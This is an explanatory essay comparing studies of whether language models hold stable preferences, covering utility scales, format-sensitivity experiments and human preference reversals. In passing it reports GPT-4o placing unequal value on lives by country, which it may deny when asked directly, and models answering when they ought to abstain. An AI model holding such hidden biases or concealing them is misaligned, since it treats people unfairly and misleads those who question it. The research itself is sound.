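Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for preferences that models had not been instructed to have. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak", "Global poverty rates decline by 10%" and "A selection of AIs are granted citizenship in Japan". They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time, asked which state of the world each model would prefer, and told it to reply only "A" or "B". They asked most questions ten times in each form and also swapped the order of the outcomes.

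They then tried to explain all of a model's choices with a scale of utility, a number for how much the model values each outcome. Since a model may choose differently when asked again, they treated each utility as a random draw from a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability that the model chooses x over y is then:

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here Φ(k) is the probability that a draw from the standard normal distribution is below k. Suppose that x has a mean of 1, y has a mean of 0, and both variances are 1. The term in brackets is then 1/√2, or about 0.71, and Φ(0.71) is about 0.76, so the model should choose x 76 per cent of the time. If the means were the same but both variances were 0.25, it should choose x 92 per cent of the time.

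The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, while the scale has only 1,000 numbers (a mean and a variance for each outcome). If the scale predicts choices within pairs it was not fitted to, it describes a real pattern in Dennett's sense. Mazeika and colleagues found that these predictions became steadily more accurate as models got larger.

They also counted cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. No scale can rank three outcomes in a way that fits these preferences. A model choosing at random would produce cycles 25 per cent of the time, because two of the eight possible sets of three choices are cycles. In the largest models, the rate was below 1 per cent. Larger models also chose more decisively and answered more consistently when the order of the outcomes was swapped.

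Larger models also placed a value on a gamble that was closer to the average value of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. This held even when the prompt did not state the probabilities. For example, the value placed on a Democrat winning the American presidency in 2028 was close to the average for the individual candidates, weighted by their chances. In such cases, the models' preferences were consistent with their estimates of what was likely, as desires and beliefs should be.

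### What the scale measures

A model's ranking of outcomes can be consistent without reflecting what the model wants. Someone who always picked the outcome that came first in the alphabet would never produce a cycle. A model might likewise rank outcomes by how good most people think they are. Its answer to a question about a kayak may only reflect how much people like kayaks, since a language model has no obvious use for one.

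Some of the other results fit this explanation. The scales of different models became more alike as the models grew, and Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because the models' training data overlaps. Preferences that come from training data could still be real, since people also pick up many of their desires from those around them. But this origin means we can't tell from the ranking alone whether a model wants an outcome or only knows that people want it.

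Looking inside the model doesn't settle this either. Mazeika and colleagues trained simple probes to predict an outcome's utility from a model's activations, and in larger models the probes did nearly as well as the fitted scale. But the probes could do as well if the activations only recorded how much people value each outcome. Telling these possibilities apart takes a careful study of behaviour, as Friedman and Duede argued about probes for truth.

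Someone who wants an outcome should also act accordingly. Mazeika and colleagues compared the utility scale with models' answers to open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire at a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time. This is well above chance if there are many paintings, but it leaves many answers unexplained. For the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the figure was 36.6 per cent. The questions were also imaginary, so the answers are weak evidence of what an agent would do with real tools.

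A single line of text can also change the scale. Mazeika and colleagues told a model it was a particular American politician and fitted a scale to its choices. The scales for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump correlated at 0.13. The method therefore yields orderly preferences for whichever character the model is playing. Without such an instruction, the scale may describe the Assistant's preferences rather than those of the model as a whole.

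### When the format changes the preference

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested whether models' apparent values stay the same when researchers change how they ask about them. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from international opinion surveys. Reversing the answer scale, so that it ran from "not at all important" to "very important", changed many of the models' replies, as did asking for the number of an answer instead of its words. These shifts were often larger than the typical difference between countries in the human surveys.

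In a less direct test, the models judged pairs of cover letters that had the same content but differed in tone, for instance individualist or collectivist. The researchers tested six such contrasts, with 100 pairs for each. Rating the letters separately instead of side by side significantly changed the models' preferences on three of the six contrasts. Asking for reasons before the rating also changed preferences on three contrasts, as did telling the model it was a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach.

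The changes caused by reordering the answers on a survey are more troubling than the others, because the order gives no reason to choose a different answer. A hiring manager and an applicant might reasonably want different things from a letter, and thinking before answering can change a person's mind.

The sharpest disagreement concerns the value of human lives. Mazeika and colleagues had fitted a curve to a model's utility for saving N lives in a given country:

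U(N) = a ln N + b

If a is 1 for both Japan and the United States and b is 2.3 higher for Japan, one Japanese life has the same utility as ten American lives, because ln 10 is about 2.3. Mazeika and colleagues reported roughly this exchange rate for GPT-4o.

Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the same 11 countries on two rating scales. On a four-point scale, where every point favoured one country or the other, GPT-4o again favoured some countries. The other scale added a middle point for "no preference", and GPT-4o chose it for every pair.

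Khan and colleagues conclude that models largely construct such answers in response to how the question is asked. Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that GPT-4o might deny any such preference if asked directly, and they took its choices to reveal a bias that the denial concealed. On that view, the middle option merely gave the model a polite way to avoid answering.

Varying the number of lives would help to decide between these views. Offered a choice between saving one person in Japan and five in the United States, with "no preference" available, a model that values all lives equally should save the five. If it values Japanese lives ten times as much as American ones, it should save the one, or perhaps answer "no preference". Khan and colleagues reported an average score for each country, which can't show whether the model's choices depended on the number of lives in this way.

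Mazeika and colleagues checked whether changes in wording affected their results. In GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the scales hardly changed when they translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options or put long software problems before the question. But all these versions forced a choice between two outcomes. The software problems were also unrelated to the preferences, whereas the chakra conversation that reversed Gemma's answers was about the topic of the questions.

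Mazeika and colleagues explain one effect of format. When GPT-4o was asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, it picked option A regardless of which was listed first. It always took the money when the sum was $10,000 and the car when the sum was $1,000. They infer that always picking A is how the model expresses indifference when it can't do so directly. Counting such cases as ties made the scale fit better in many models. This explains why order matters in close cases, but not why a strong preference should disappear when a middle option becomes available.

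### Human preference reversals

People's preferences also depend on how the question is worded. In a 1981 experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a disease expected to kill 600 people. Given a choice between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and one with a one-in-three chance of saving all 600, 72 per cent of participants chose the certain option. Other participants read that 400 people would die under the first programme, which is the same outcome, and only 22 per cent chose it.

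Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic had found another kind of reversal in 1971. They offered people a bet with a good chance of a small prize and a bet with a small chance of a large one. Many people chose the safer bet but then asked a higher price for the long shot. Suppose that a woman chooses the safe bet, values it at $8, and values the long shot at $12. Her prices imply that she prefers the long shot, so her preferences form a cycle:

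safe bet ≻ long shot ~ $12 ≻ $8 ~ safe bet

The sign ~ means she is indifferent between the two. She might never produce a cycle if she only chose between bets or only priced them. The contradiction appears when her choices and prices are combined. Similarly, a model can have very few cycles in forced choices, as Mazeika and colleagues found, and still change its preferences when the format changes, as Khan and colleagues found.

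Nobody concludes from these experiments that people have no desires. The woman wants money, and would surely take $12 over $8 however the question was worded. But she may have no settled preference between two bets of similar value, and may form one only when asked. GPT-4o's choices between money and a car follow the same pattern, with firm preferences at the extremes and arbitrary answers in between.

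It is harder to say whether models are less stable than people. Khan and colleagues compared how much format changed models' answers with how much answers differed between countries in the human surveys. They did not reverse the order of the answers for human respondents, and averaging over many people hides how much each person's answers vary. Their comparison shows that the effects of format are large enough to mislead someone studying cultural values, but it does not show that people's answers would have been more stable.

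People may also reverse a preference as time passes. Mazeika and colleagues offered models $1,000 now or a different sum later, and found that the choices of larger models increasingly fitted a hyperbolic curve, as people's tend to. On one such curve, a sum A after a delay of D months is worth:

A / (1 + kD)

If k is 0.1, $1,080 in a month is worth $982 today, so $1,000 now is better. If both payments are delayed by a year, the $1,000 is worth $455 today and the $1,080 is worth $470, so the larger payment is better. Someone with these values would plan to wait for the larger sum, then take the smaller one once it was available. The models only compared later payments with an immediate one, so the experiment did not test whether their preferences reverse in this way.

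### Which desires the evidence supports

The disposition to follow instructions has the broadest support, because it predicts what a model will do across very different tasks. It explains why agents pursue the goals users set, and why Gemma reversed most of its answers about general facts on opposite day. It can also persist when an instruction reverses everything else a model appears to want. But it has limits, since models refuse some requests and often keep answering questions when heavy penalties mean they should abstain.

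The evidence for instructed goals is also good, at least while a task lasts. When an agent's first approach fails and it tries two others, we could have predicted this from its goal but not from any single step. A goal can last much longer if it is in a file that the agent reads each day, but only while the file still contains the goal and the program still has the agent read it.

The case for persistent preferences is weaker than the case for persistent beliefs, and it depends on how fine-grained the preferences are. GPT-4o preferred $10,000 to a car whichever option came first, but its ranking of countries disappeared when it was allowed to say that it had no preference. A refusal to help with weapons is better evidence of a preference than a ranking of kayaks, because to refuse, the model has to act against a request.

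Beliefs have passed a harder test than any of these preferences. Smolin and Wilder used models' answers in some formats to predict their decisions in others, and predicted them well even on unfamiliar subjects. The closest test for preferences compared fitted scales with answers to open questions, and even the largest models often named something other than the predicted favourite. However, those models date from 2024 or earlier, and larger ones did better. A fair comparison would fit a scale to a current model's forced choices and use it to predict what the model does as an agent when nobody has told it which outcome to pursue.
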